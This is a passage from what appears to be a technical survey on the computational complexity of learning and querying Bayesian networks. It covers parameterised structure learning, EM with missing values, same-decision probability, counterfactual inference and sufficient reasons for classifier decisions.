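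Learning remains hard even when the superstructure has a small vertex cover. It is W[1]-hard with the size of the vertex cover as the parameter, a result that Ganian and Korchemna trace to a reduction by Ordyniak and Szeider. Suppose three variables are hubs and each of 1,000 others is linked only to the hubs. The hubs form a vertex cover of size three, but each hub can still have a long list of candidate parent sets drawn from the other 1,000 variables. Learning is also W[1]-hard with the treewidth of the superstructure as the parameter, though it takes polynomial time for each fixed treewidth, with an exponent that grows with the treewidth.

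The feedback edge number does work. It is the smallest number k of edges whose removal leaves the superstructure without loops. Ganian and Korchemna's algorithm first shrinks the problem in two ways:

1. It removes each variable that has only one neighbour and adds the best score this variable could contribute to the neighbour's local scores.
2. It replaces each long chain of variables that have exactly two neighbours with three variables whose scores reproduce every way the chain could affect the rest of the graph.

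The reduced problem has at most 16k variables. A connected superstructure with 1,000 variables and 1,001 edges has k = 2, so at most 32 variables remain, which is about the limit of exact search over subsets. In the example with three hubs, however, k is at least 1,998 if all 1,000 other variables are linked to all three hubs.

This parameter can be large even on simple graphs. A row of 100 triangles, each joined to the next by a single edge, has k = 100. Ganian and Korchemna therefore define a local version that, roughly, counts only the loops through any one node. In this example, the local version equals 1. Learning is also fixed-parameter tractable in the local version, but it requires a different algorithm because, under standard assumptions, no comparable shrinking step exists.

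Simpler scores make learning much easier. A score is additive if the local score of a parent set is the sum of the scores of its members.

| Parameter of the superstructure | Any scores | Additive scores |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback edge number | FPT | FPT |
| Local feedback edge number | FPT | FPT |
| Vertex cover number | W[1]-hard | FPT |
| Treewidth | W[1]-hard | FPT |

With additive scores, finding the best polytree takes only polynomial time. But an additive score cannot represent parents that matter only in combination. In the example with two coins, each coin alone scores zero, so the pair also scores zero. Ganian and Korchemna point out that some practical algorithms for thousands of variables use approximate scores that are close to additive.

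The learned network can have large treewidth even when the superstructure has small treewidth. If the superstructure is a star, for instance, the best network may be the one described earlier whose centre has 30 parents.

### Networks that stay easy to query

An analyst who wants exact answers later can require the learned network to have treewidth at most w, for some small w. Limiting only the number of parents is not enough, as the grids described earlier show.

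The width limit makes the graph harder to find. At width 1, no variable can have two parents, because moralising would create a triangle. The score is then a sum over links, and Chow and Liu's algorithm applies. At width 2, a variable may have two parents whose joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. The algorithm must then choose groups of three variables that fit together, and the best group may exclude several others that have a higher total score. Nie and colleagues report that Korhonen and Parviainen proved the problem NP-hard for every width limit above 1 by adapting Srebro's proof for undirected models. Korhonen and Parviainen's exact algorithm takes about 3ⁿ · n^w time. For 20 variables, 3ⁿ is more than 3,000 times larger than the 2ⁿ that exact search needs without the limit.

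Nie and colleagues developed two methods for larger problems. The first is an integer program that chooses the graph and an elimination order together, with constraints that keep the order's width within the limit. The number of constraints grows with the cube of the number of variables, and above 50 variables this method was much slower than the second and found much worse networks. The second method draws random k-trees, which are graphs of treewidth k in which any added edge would raise the treewidth. For each k-tree, it looks for a high-scoring network whose moral graph is a subgraph of the k-tree. It was fairly accurate on public data sets with up to 100 variables, but it does not guarantee the best network.

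Bounding the treewidth does not seem to reduce accuracy much. Nie and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it appeared to improve the fit to held-out data (records not used for learning). An improvement is plausible because a simpler model is less able to fit noise in the sample. They also cite evidence that networks of small treewidth are expressive enough for real data. Finding the exact optimum also seems worthwhile. In *Impact of Learning Strategies on the Quality of Bayesian Networks*, networks learned by exact methods consistently performed well on held-out data.

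Small treewidth also makes bad answers easier to diagnose, because it allows exact inference, which leaves the model as the only possible source of error. When a network has large treewidth, the user cannot easily tell whether a bad answer comes from a poor learned graph or from the approximate inference.

Merging networks can raise treewidth, even when each network is simple. For example, several hospitals might each learn a network and then merge them. Torrijos and colleagues explain that if the merged network keeps every dependence found by any hospital, it often becomes too dense for exact inference. Their method starts from such a network and removes the links that matter least for the dependences in the original networks. In their experiments, the result was about the same size as the original networks.

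### Missing values and hidden variables

Counting works only if every record is complete. Suppose a clinic wants to learn a network with one arrow, from flu to congestion, and has tested only half of its 200 patients for flu:

| Patients | Congested | Not congested |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, flu | 16 | 4 |
| Tested, no flu | 20 | 60 |
| Not tested | 50 | 50 |

For an untested patient with congestion, the likelihood is P(flu) · P(congestion given flu) + P(no flu) · P(congestion given no flu). The logarithm of this sum does not split into a separate term for each table, so the analyst can no longer maximise the likelihood one table at a time.

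The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) gets around this by filling in the missing values with probabilities. The tested patients give initial estimates of 0.2 for flu, 0.8 for congestion given flu and 0.25 for congestion given no flu. Under these estimates, an untested patient has flu with probability 0.444 if congested and 0.0625 if not. The 100 untested patients, 50 of whom are congested, therefore count as 50 × 0.444 + 50 × 0.0625 = 25.3 cases of flu. Adding the 20 tested cases and dividing by 200 raises the estimate for flu to 0.227. The same fractional counts give 0.843 for congestion given flu and 0.309 for congestion given no flu. EM then recomputes the untested patients' probabilities from the new estimates and repeats the process.

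Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and under mild conditions the process approaches a point where small changes to the tables no longer help. That point need not be the maximum. Suppose the model has a two-valued class variable that is never recorded, and the initial tables are the same for both values. Every record then has the same class probabilities, so the fractional counts are proportional and the updated tables are again the same for both values. This repeats in every round, whatever the data, so users start EM from several random points and keep the best result. EM also assumes that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, given what the clinic recorded. If physicians test mainly patients who seem feverish and do not record the fever, the estimates will be wrong.

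Each round of EM computes posteriors for every incomplete record, a task that is #P-hard in general but easy at small treewidth. Nie and colleagues give this as another reason to bound the treewidth during learning. Even checking whether a given set of probability tables assigns the data a likelihood above zero is NP-hard, because for a single incomplete record this is the possibility question discussed earlier.

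Finding the probability tables that maximize the likelihood is hard even on a tree. If a hidden variable with r values has two observed children, the model can match their observed frequencies exactly only if the table of their counts is a sum of r non-negative tables, each with proportional rows. Vavasis proved in 2009 that deciding whether such a sum exists is NP-hard when r is part of the input. An algorithm that always found the maximum likelihood could decide this by comparing its result with the likelihood of a perfect match. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the maximum-likelihood tables, which is the goal of EM, for every input, even though inference in this three-node tree is trivial.

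Incomplete records also make it harder to search for a graph, because the score is no longer a sum of local scores. Scoring a single candidate graph may take a full run of EM.

### How many records are enough

Separate from the computing time is the question of how many records determine a good network. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the learned and true distributions assign to any event. If the true network has n variables with d values each and at most p parameters, then to get this distance below ε it is enough to have a number of records proportional to

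(1/ε²) · [ p · log(nd/ε) + a smaller term ]

for a fixed probability of success. The number of records thus grows a little faster than the number of parameters, and halving the error roughly quadruples it.

Brustle and others had earlier given a similar bound based on the largest number of parents, k, with n · d^(k+1) in place of p. The new bound is much better when only a few variables have many parents. Suppose a network has 30 two-valued variables, one with 20 parents and the others with none. It has about a million parameters, whereas n · d^(k+1) is about 63 million.

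The method behind the bound first lists finitely many candidate networks. If two networks share a graph and every row of their tables agrees to within ε/n, their distributions are within ε of each other, so a sufficiently fine grid of table entries approximates every possible network to within ε. The algorithm then compares the candidates against the data in a tournament. The number of records it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but it must still go through the whole list, so its running time is exponential in the number of records. A clinic could therefore have enough data to determine a good network and still be unable to compute it this way.

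## Relevance and counterfactual questions about a conclusion

For the congested patient, the network gives "no flu" with probability 0.686. Before acting on this conclusion, the physician may want to know whether the patient's answer to one more question, or a small error in a probability table, could reverse it. If another patient did have flu, she may ask whether the congestion would have occurred without it. A single posterior probability cannot answer any of these questions, and answering the last one requires information that a Bayesian network does not contain.

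### Could an unobserved fact change the conclusion?

The calculation behind "no flu" sums out season and allergy. Entering each possible value as further evidence shows whether either of them mattered:

| Learned, besides congestion | Probability of learning it | P(flu) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | | 0.314 | no flu |
| winter | 0.443 | 0.560 | flu |
| not winter | 0.557 | 0.117 | no flu |
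| allergy | 0.548 | 0.106 | no flu |
| no allergy | 0.452 | 0.566 | flu |

Kwisthout calls a conclusion MAP-independent of a variable if it would be the same whatever value the variable turned out to have. The conclusion "no flu" depends on both the season and the allergy.

MAP-independence is easier to satisfy than statistical independence. If the patient has no congestion, the probability of flu is 0.052 in winter and 0.011 otherwise. The season changes the probability of flu, but "no flu" is more probable in both cases. Kwisthout argues that an explanation listing every statistically dependent variable would be too long, because many of those variables cannot affect which hypothesis is most probable.

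Even an unsurprising observation can reverse a conclusion. In one of Kwisthout's examples, a part is in its default state with probability 0.6 and faulty otherwise. A hypothesis has probability 0.6 if the part is in its default state and 0.3 if it is faulty. Its overall probability is 0.48, so it is more likely false than true. Learning that the part is in its default state, the more likely state, raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.6 and reverses the conclusion. A user who assumes that unmentioned parts are working would therefore disagree with the network's conclusion without knowing why.

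Some variables change a conclusion only in combination. Suppose facts B and E are independent, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A hypothesis has probability 0.6 if both hold, 0.2 if only E holds, and 0.3 if E does not hold. Learning about only one of the facts leaves the hypothesis's probability at 0.44 or lower, but learning that both hold raises it to 0.6. Kwisthout calls the rejection of this hypothesis weakly MAP-independent of the two facts, because neither can change it alone. Strong MAP-independence requires that no combination of values can change it. For 20 binary variables, the weak test takes 40 MAP computations, whereas the strong test may require trying all 2²⁰ combinations.

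Kwisthout proved that a decision version of the strong test is co-NP^PP-complete. In this class, every "no" answer has a certificate that a polynomial-time procedure can check with a PP oracle. Here the certificate is a combination of values that overturns the conclusion. The hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding, for a formula whose variables are split into two groups, whether every assignment to the first group lets a majority of assignments to the second satisfy the formula. Kwisthout's example is "not (x₁ and x₂), or x₃ or x₄", with x₁ and x₂ in the first group. If both are true, three of the four assignments to x₃ and x₄ satisfy the formula, and otherwise all four do. The top node in the usual network of coins and operator nodes therefore remains more likely to be true than false, whatever values the first two coins take.

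The theorem replaces the real question with whether the joint probability of the conclusion, the evidence and each combination of values exceeds one fixed threshold. Kwisthout gives a small network for which no threshold is suitable. The replacement seems unnecessary, because a certificate can specify a combination of values and a rival hypothesis that is at least as probable as the conclusion, and a PP oracle can compare the two hypotheses. The hardness proof also applies to the real question, because its hypothesis has only two values.

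A user might prefer to see the largest set of variables that cannot change the conclusion, even jointly. Kwisthout placed this problem in NP^(NP^PP), where the checking procedure may call an oracle for NP^PP, but could not prove it complete for that class.

A short extension of Park and Darwiche's proof for polytrees shows that small treewidth alone does not make the strong test easy. In their chain, coin flips set the variables of a formula with m clauses, and the last node shows whether a randomly chosen clause holds. The extension adds a hypothesis that is true with probability m/(2m − 1) if the clause holds, and false otherwise. With ten clauses, the hypothesis has probability 10/19 if the coin flips satisfy all of them and at most 9/19 if they miss one. Learning the results of the flips can therefore raise the hypothesis's probability above 1/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

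The strong test is fixed-parameter tractable when four quantities are all small: the treewidth, the number of values per variable, the number of hypothesis variables and the number of variables the user asks about. A question about a single variable is feasible to answer whenever MAP is, and Kwisthout suggests that this may be enough for typical decision-support systems. He leaves to future work the empirical question of whether such answers help users understand a system's advice.

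### How likely is the conclusion to survive?

A conclusion counts as MAP-dependent even if the observation that would overturn it is extremely improbable. The same-decision probability (SDP), which Darwiche and Choi introduced in 2010, takes the probabilities into account. If e is the evidence and h ranges over the possible values of some unobserved variables, then

SDP = Σₕ P(h given e) · [same decision after learning h]

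where the bracket is 1 if the decision stays the same and 0 if it changes. For "no flu" at a threshold of 0.5, only "not winter" preserves the decision, so the SDP for observing the season is 0.557. For observing both season and allergy it is 0.671, because flu becomes the likelier answer only in winter without an allergy. The second figure is higher because an allergy can restore a conclusion that winter had overturned. For a two-valued hypothesis and a threshold of 0.5, the SDP is 1 exactly when the decision is MAP-independent of the variables in question.

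The SDP can be below one half, as it is for the decision to prescribe an antiviral because the probability of flu exceeds 0.3. The physician would keep that decision only on learning that the season is winter, so its SDP is 0.443, and learning the season would more likely than not change the decision. Because the SDP depends so much on the threshold, *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) studies how robust it is to changes in the threshold.

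A more probable conclusion can be more likely to change when new evidence is observed. *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) compares two settings of a network with four sensors, two of which have been read. In the first, the hypothesis has probability 0.775, and the same-decision probability (SDP), the probability that reading the other two sensors would leave the decision unchanged, is 0.781. In the second, the hypothesis has a probability of only 0.599, but the SDP is 1 because no reading of the remaining sensors could bring that probability below 0.5.

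The SDP can also help to choose the next question. If the physician asks about the season first, her new decision would not change after learning about the allergy with probability 0.886 on average. If she asks about the allergy first, the corresponding probability is 0.877, so the season is the slightly better question.

The SDP does not measure what is at stake. In an investment example by Chen and colleagues, the decision not to invest has an SDP of 99%, but observing two facts first would raise the expected return from $500,000 to $1,180,000, because the remaining 1% is an enormous opportunity. An investor who cares about the average return should pay up to $680,000 for the observations, though Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious investor might not pay for them.

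Choi, Xue and Darwiche proved in 2012 that deciding whether the same-decision probability (SDP) exceeds a given number is PP^PP-complete. Whether a term counts toward the SDP depends on whether a posterior passes a threshold, and deciding that is PP-complete. The problem is therefore a majority question in which each vote depends on the answer to another majority question.

Chen and colleagues show that an oracle for the inner question is enough. Their procedure samples a complete assignment and, if it matches the evidence, queries the oracle on whether the decision would stand given the sampled values of the variables in question. To test whether the SDP for the season exceeds 0.5, the procedure accepts with probability 0.75 if the decision stands, 0.25 if it changes and 0.5 if the sampled patient has no congestion. The overall probability of acceptance is 0.183 × 0.75 + 0.1455 × 0.25 +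 0.6715 × 0.5 = 0.509, which is above one half, so the SDP exceeds 0.5. PP^PP contains the classes for the MPE, posteriors and MAP, though nobody has proved that it is larger.

Computing the SDP is NP-hard even in naive Bayes networks, where posteriors are easy to compute. Chen and colleagues reduce from the partition problem, which de Campos also used for MAP. Each number c becomes a feature that multiplies the odds of the class by 2^c or 2^(−c). The class starts at probability 1/2, below a threshold of 2/3. The probability that it is still below the threshold once all the features are known exceeds 1/2 exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, which can be split this way because 3 = 2 + 1, this probability is 0.559. When the numbers are large, the table entries become too long to write down, but scaling down the exponents and rounding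 solves this, as in de Campos's proof.

In a naive Bayes network, by contrast, a program can easily check whether observing more features could change a yes-or-no decision. It gives every unobserved feature the value that counts most against the decision and checks whether the decision stands. Chen and colleagues use bounds computed this way to shorten a search over the features' values. On a naive Bayes network with 30 unobserved features and 1.6 billion combinations of values, their program took at most 15.5 seconds, while plain enumeration did not finish in 20 minutes. In general networks, the worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of unobserved variables.

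### Which facts belong in the explanation?

MAP gives a value to every variable the user selects, relevant or not. Yuan and Lim (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, instead let the method choose which of the selected variables to mention. The most relevant explanation is the partial assignment x with the highest generalised Bayes factor,

GBF(x; e) = P(e given x) / P(e given not x)

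For congestion, with flu and allergy as the selected variables, the best candidates are:

| Explanation | P(congestion) if true | P(congestion) if false | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| allergy | 0.720 | 0.198 | 3.64 |
| no flu, allergy | 0.700 | 0.218 | 3.22 |
| flu | 0.824 | 0.258 | 3.20 |
| flu, allergy | 0.950 | 0.316 | 3.01 |

The answer is "allergy", whereas MAP over the same two variables gives "no flu, allergy". Once an allergy is known, adding flu raises the probability of congestion only from 0.7 to 0.95, a factor of 1.36. Yuan and Lim use this conditional factor to measure how relevant an additional fact is.

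With n two-valued variables there are 3ⁿ − 1 candidate explanations, because each variable may be true, false or absent. The decision version is in NP^PP, since a PP oracle can help check the factor of a proposed explanation. In *Most Relevant Explanation*, Yuan, Lim and Littman (2011) proved the problem NP^PP-complete when the number of variables in the explanation is specified, and conjectured that the unrestricted problem is also NP^PP-complete.

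### How much does a table entry matter?

Table entries come from experts or limited data, so a conclusion may rest on a number that is slightly wrong. One-way sensitivity analysis varies one entry X and adjusts the others in its row so that they still sum to 1. Kwisthout and van der Gaag (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning*, explain that the posterior is then a quotient of two linear functions of X. If X is the probability of flu in winter, which the table gives as 0.2, the congested patient's probability of flu is

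(0.4075X + 0.0215) / (0.3275X + 0.263)

The posterior exceeds 0.5 only if X is above 0.451, more than twice the table's value, so the conclusion "no flu" does not depend on a precise estimate of X. The antiviral decision does, because the posterior falls below 0.3 when X is below 0.186, and a clinic with 100 winter patients could easily estimate X as 0.18 instead of 0.2.

A program can find the four constants by computing the posterior for at most three values of X, so the analysis takes polynomial time at bounded treewidth. Varying several entries is harder. Parameter tuning is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for a given set of entries brings a posterior up to a target q. Kwisthout and van der Gaag proved this problem NP^PP-complete in general and NP-complete on polytrees. If the entries come from a bounded number of tables, it is PP-complete.

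Tuning an entry is closely connected to MAP. As long as its denominator stays positive, a quotient of two linear functions of X either only rises or only falls as X increases, so the best value of X is at one end of its range. If the entry is the bias of a coin, the ends are 0 and 1, and tuning amounts to choosing how the coin lands. But extreme values are rarely plausible corrections. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) shows how to find the change to several entries that meets a target while disturbing the distribution as little as possible.

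### What would have happened otherwise?

Suppose a patient had flu and congestion, and the physician asks whether the congestion would have occurred without the flu. This differs from two simpler questions about congestion without flu:

| Question | Answer | Model required |
|---|---|---|
| How often are patients without flu congested? | 0.258 | Bayesian network |
| How often would patients be congested if nobody could catch flu? | 0.250 | causal Bayesian network |
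| Would this patient, who had both, have been congested without flu? | between 0.126 and 0.238 | structural causal model |

In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows represent causes. To model an intervention on a variable, one deletes the arrows into it and sets its value. The first two answers differ because patients without flu are less likely to have come in winter and so slightly more likely to have an allergy, whereas preventing flu would not change anyone's allergies.

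The third question is counterfactual, and even the correct causal arrows and tables do not determine its answer. A structural causal model adds hidden causes, a probability distribution over them, and functions that set every other variable from its causes. Suppose the hidden cause of congestion is a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a patient is congested when U is below the table's probability of congestion given their illnesses. The answer is then 0.238. In another model, the same rule applies to patients with flu, but those without flu are congested when U is above one minus that probability. This model has the same tables and predicts the same effects of interventions, but its answer is 0.126. If congestion had probability 0.5 both with and without flu, the answer could be anything from 0 to 1.

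Once the model is complete, a twin network reduces the counterfactual to ordinary inference:

1. Copy every variable that has causes in the model. The originals represent what happened, and the copies represent the imagined case.
2. Connect the copies in the same way as the originals, and let both sides share the variables without causes, which here are the season and the hidden causes.
3. Enter the observations, flu and congestion, on the original side.
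4. On the other side, delete the arrows into the copy of flu and set it to "no".
5. Compute the posterior of the copy of congestion.

The shared variables carry what the observations reveal about this patient over to the imagined case.

In *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Han, Chen and Darwiche prove that if the causal model's graph has treewidth w, the twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1, and that no smaller bound holds in general. Their proof takes an elimination order for the original graph and inserts each variable's copy directly after it. Each set of variables that elimination brings together then gains at most one copy of each member, so w + 1 variables become at most 2w + 2. For the congestion network, adding hidden causes raises the treewidth from 2 to 3, so the twin network's treewidth is at most 7. For a question that compares N cases, the corresponding network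 has treewidth at most N(w + 1) − 1.

Counterfactual inference is therefore tractable whenever ordinary inference in the same causal model is, but it may require the square of the time and memory. At width 20 with two-valued variables, the largest table could grow from about two million entries to over four trillion. In experiments on random networks with 50 to 300 variables, the widths found for twin networks were always less than twice those of the original networks, and often much less.

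The bound also does not cover how many values the hidden causes need. A two-valued variable with k two-valued causes can respond to them in 2^(2^k) ways, and a hidden cause that allows for every response needs that many values. This is 16 for two causes and 65,536 for four.

Analysts rarely know the functions. If they have only the graph and some data, they must first find out whether these determine the answer or only narrow it to a range. Small treewidth also helps less when no model is given. In *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025) study whether any causal model fits a given list of statements about probabilities. If the statements are linear inequalities about observed events, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of values per variable and the treewidth of a graph that links variables appearing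 in the same probability. Under standard assumptions, this no longer holds once the statements involve interventions.

### The queries compared

The table gives the complexity of each query's decision version. If P ≠ NP, no problem listed as complete or hard has a polynomial-time algorithm. None of these results relies on the exponential time hypothesis. Two entries in the last column are derivations. The co-NP-completeness of MAP-independence follows from the chain argument above, and the SDP is in PP because a polynomial-time computation can replace the oracle.

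| Query | In general | At bounded treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Posterior | PP-complete | polynomial time |
| MAP | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |
| MAP-independence of a set of variables | co-NP^PP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Largest set that cannot change the conclusion | in NP^(NP^PP), completeness open | in NP^NP |
| Same-decision probability | PP^PP-complete | in PP, NP-hard |
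| Most relevant explanation | in NP^PP, complete if its size is specified | in NP |
| Tuning one table entry | PP-complete | polynomial time |
| Tuning any number of entries | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |
| Counterfactual in a complete causal model | PP-complete | polynomial time |

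## Sufficient reasons for a classifier's decision

A physician who records the season, allergy status and congestion of every patient can use the congestion network as a classifier. The network computes the probability of flu from these three features, and the decision is "flu" if the probability is at least 0.5 and "no flu" otherwise. Only eight different patients are possible:

| Winter (S) | Allergy (A) | Congestion (C) | P(flu) | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
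|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | flu | {S=1, A=0, C=1} |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.253 | no flu | {A=1} |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | no flu | {C=0} |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | no flu | {A=1}, {C=0} |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.296 | no flu | {S=0} |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.067 | no flu | {S=0}, {A=1} |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 | no flu | {S=0}, {C=0} |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.009 | no flu | {S=0}, {A=1}, {C=0} |

The decision is "flu" exactly when S=1, A=0 and C=1. This rule contains no probabilities, but it gives the same decision as the network for every patient. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) calls such a rule the classifier's decision function. Different thresholds can give the same function. For example, the physician who prescribes an antiviral at a probability of 0.3 follows the same rule, because no patient has a probability between 0.3 and 0.5.

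### Sufficient, complete and necessary reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of the patient's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. For a patient with S=0, A=1 and C=1, the decision is "no flu". The probability of flu never exceeds 0.296 outside winter (S=0), so S=0 alone guarantees this decision. It never exceeds 0.253 with an allergy (A=1), so A=1 alone does too. The pair {S=0, A=1} also guarantees the decision, but it is not minimal.

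The network also gives "no flu" when the physician knows only that a patient is congested, but C=1 is not a sufficient reason, because the decision changes in winter if the patient has no allergy. Shih and colleagues point out that a sufficient reason always has a same-decision probability of 1. The definition does not depend on how likely the other features' values are, and unlike Shapley values, it does not assign weights to the features.

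Shih and colleagues introduced sufficient reasons as "PI-explanations", after the prime implicants of logic. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gave them their current name and added two related notions. The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or", which gives "S=0 or A=1" for this patient. A feature value is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason. This patient has no necessary values, but all three of the flu patient's values are necessary.

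Changing exactly one necessary value always changes the decision, but changing two may not. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when Z is true and X equals Y. If all three variables are true, each value is necessary, but making both X and Y false leaves the decision at "yes".

Darwiche and Hirth use the term "necessary reason" only when the necessary values are themselves sufficient, which makes them the only sufficient reason. In the later paper *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026), a necessary reason instead identifies a smallest set of changes that can alter the decision. The patient with S=0, A=1 and C=1 has one necessary reason in this sense, "S=0 or A=1". Violating it requires changing both values, which gives the patient with flu.

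### The cost for an arbitrary network

Checking whether a set of feature values guarantees a decision is the strong test of MAP-independence, where the set is the evidence and the remaining features are the variables being tested. Kwisthout's hardness proof applies here too, so the check is co-NP^PP-complete for arbitrary networks.

Finding one sufficient reason is at least as hard as deciding whether a classifier always gives the same output, because the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when it does. de Colnet and Marquis (2023) use this argument in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* to show that finding one reason is NP-hard for unrestricted formulas. For networks, the problem is co-NP^PP-hard by the proof about MAP-independence. Deciding whether a reason with at most k values exists is in NP^(NP^PP), because the set of values is a certificate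 that an oracle can check.

Part of the difficulty comes from unobserved variables. If every variable except the class is a feature, a program can compute each decision with a few table look-ups, and the check is in co-NP.

### Compiling the decision function

A program can convert the decision function once into a form that makes checks easy, rather than running the network again for every check. One such form is an ordered binary decision diagram. To classify a case, one starts at the top node and follows the edge for the value of the feature at each node until reaching an output. The features come in the same order on every path. The diagram for the congestion example needs only three nodes. S=0 leads straight to "no flu", S=1 leads to A, and A=0 leads to C.

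Chan and Darwiche devised the first compilation method, for naive Bayes classifiers, in 2003. Shih and colleagues give the example of a university admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features. In a naive Bayes classifier, the logarithm of the odds is a sum. Here the sum starts at −0.85, because the prior probability of admission is 0.3, and each feature adds a number. The student is admitted if the total is at least zero.

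| Feature | Adds if yes | Adds if no | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good grades | 2.18 | −3.39 | 5.57 |
| Work experience | 2.26 | −3.11 | 5.38 |
| First-time applicant | 1.25 | −0.98 | 2.23 |
| Passed entrance exam | 0.98 | −0.35 | 1.33 |

The compiler builds the diagram one feature at a time:

1. It branches on the values of the next feature.
2. At the end of each branch, it works out the classifier that remains, which has fewer features and a new starting total.
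3. It merges branches whose remaining classifiers make the same decision for all values of the remaining features.

Suppose the diagram tests work experience, first application, exam and grades, in that order. A first-time applicant with work experience who failed the exam has a total of 2.32 before grades are counted. A first-time applicant without work experience who passed has a total of −1.73. In both cases good grades lead to admission and poor grades to rejection, so the branches merge. The finished diagram has six nodes, while the full tree has fifteen.

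Merging also limits the size of the diagram. After testing i of n two-valued features, there are at most 2^i branches. The remaining features can add at most 2^(n−i) different amounts, so there are at most 2^(n−i) + 1 different remaining classifiers. The smaller of these two limits is largest near i = n/2, so the diagram has O(2^(n/2)) nodes. Shih and colleagues extended the method to latent-tree classifiers, which have hidden variables between the class and the features, with a bound of O(2^(3n/4)) nodes.

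They also compiled into a decision diagram a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes with 91% accuracy. The diagram has 630 nodes and covers all 65,536 possible voting records. One Republican's record has 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest with nine votes. Across all possible records, the classifier has 506 different sufficient reasons, each with nine to thirteen votes, so every reason includes more than half of the votes.

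Shih and colleagues proved that compilation is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers. They used the partition problem, which is also used to prove that the same-decision probability is hard to compute. With features built as in that proof, exactly half of all cases have a positive total if the numbers cannot be split into two groups with equal sums, and fewer than half do if they can. Counting the positive cases takes linear time once the diagram exists, so a fast compiler would give a fast way to solve the partition problem.

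A stronger limit holds even if P = NP. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (Chubarian, Joyce and Turán, 2025) cites a proof that some functions of the kind naive Bayes classifiers compute have only exponentially large ordered diagrams, whatever the order of the features, so no compiler could produce small ones.

### Finding reasons in a diagram

A program can check whether a set of feature values guarantees the decision by following every path in the diagram that agrees with those values. The set guarantees the decision if all these paths end at the same output. To find one sufficient reason, the program starts with all the feature values and removes them one at a time, restoring any value whose removal would allow another decision. De Colnet and Marquis note that this takes polynomial time for both ordered diagrams and decision trees.

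The result depends on the order of removal and may not be the shortest possible reason. For a student with "yes" on all four features, removing grades first leaves work experience, first application and exam. No feature can be dropped from this set, but work experience and grades form a shorter sufficient reason.

Finding a smallest reason is NP-hard even when the diagram is available, by a reduction from Vertex Cover. For a given graph, the classifier has one switch per edge and one binary feature per node. The first switch that is on selects its edge, and the output is "yes" if either end of that edge has the value 1. The output is also "yes" if all switches are off. An ordered diagram for this function needs at most three nodes per edge.

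When all switches are off and all nodes have the value 1, a sufficient reason must include, for every edge, either its switch or one of its ends. If it omitted all three for some edge, turning on only that edge's switch and setting both ends to 0 would give "no". Any set that meets this condition guarantees "yes". Replacing each switch in the set with an end of its edge never makes the set larger, so a smallest sufficient reason has as many values as a smallest vertex cover.

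The problem is easy for monotone classifiers, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns a positive decision negative. For these classifiers, which include the admissions classifier, Shih and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest reasons in time linear in the size of the diagram.

### The complete reason as a circuit

The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Darwiche and Hirth avoid listing them by computing the complete reason as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. Their method starts from an ordered diagram or a more general kind of circuit, Decision-DNNF. These are logical circuits, unlike the arithmetic circuits that compute probabilities. For "no flu", the diagram corresponds to the formula

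S=0, or (S=1 and (A=1, or (A=0 and C=0)))

The method has two steps:

1. **Consensus.** At each feature, add an option that applies when both branches give the decision, so that the feature's value does not matter. For S, the new option is "A=1, or (A=0 and C=0)". For A, it is "C=0".
2. **Filtering.** Delete every option that requires a value the patient does not have.

For the patient with S=0, A=1 and C=1, filtering removes everything that requires S=1, A=0 or C=0, leaving "S=0 or A=1". Without the first step, only S=0 would remain, because A=1 appears in the original formula only together with S=1.

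Both steps take linear time, even when there are exponentially many sufficient reasons. A program can then use the resulting circuit to find all the necessary values in time proportional to the circuit's size times the number of features. It can also determine in linear time whether a decision is biased, meaning that changing only protected features, such as ethnicity, could reverse it.

A decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. In another admissions example, by Darwiche and Hirth, the protected feature is whether an applicant comes from a rich town. The classifier admits an applicant called Robin, and there are five sufficient reasons for the decision. Three mention the town, but the decision is unbiased because the other two do not. Those three reasons still prove that the classifier would make a biased decision about someone else.

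This kind of test requires all the sufficient reasons. Shih and colleagues' 2018 algorithm may miss some, because it is based on a method that finds only enough prime implicants to describe the function. For the rule "X if Z is true, otherwise Y", the pairs "X and Z" and "Y and not Z" describe it fully. When X, Y and Z are all true, "X and Y" is also a sufficient reason, but the algorithm may not report it.

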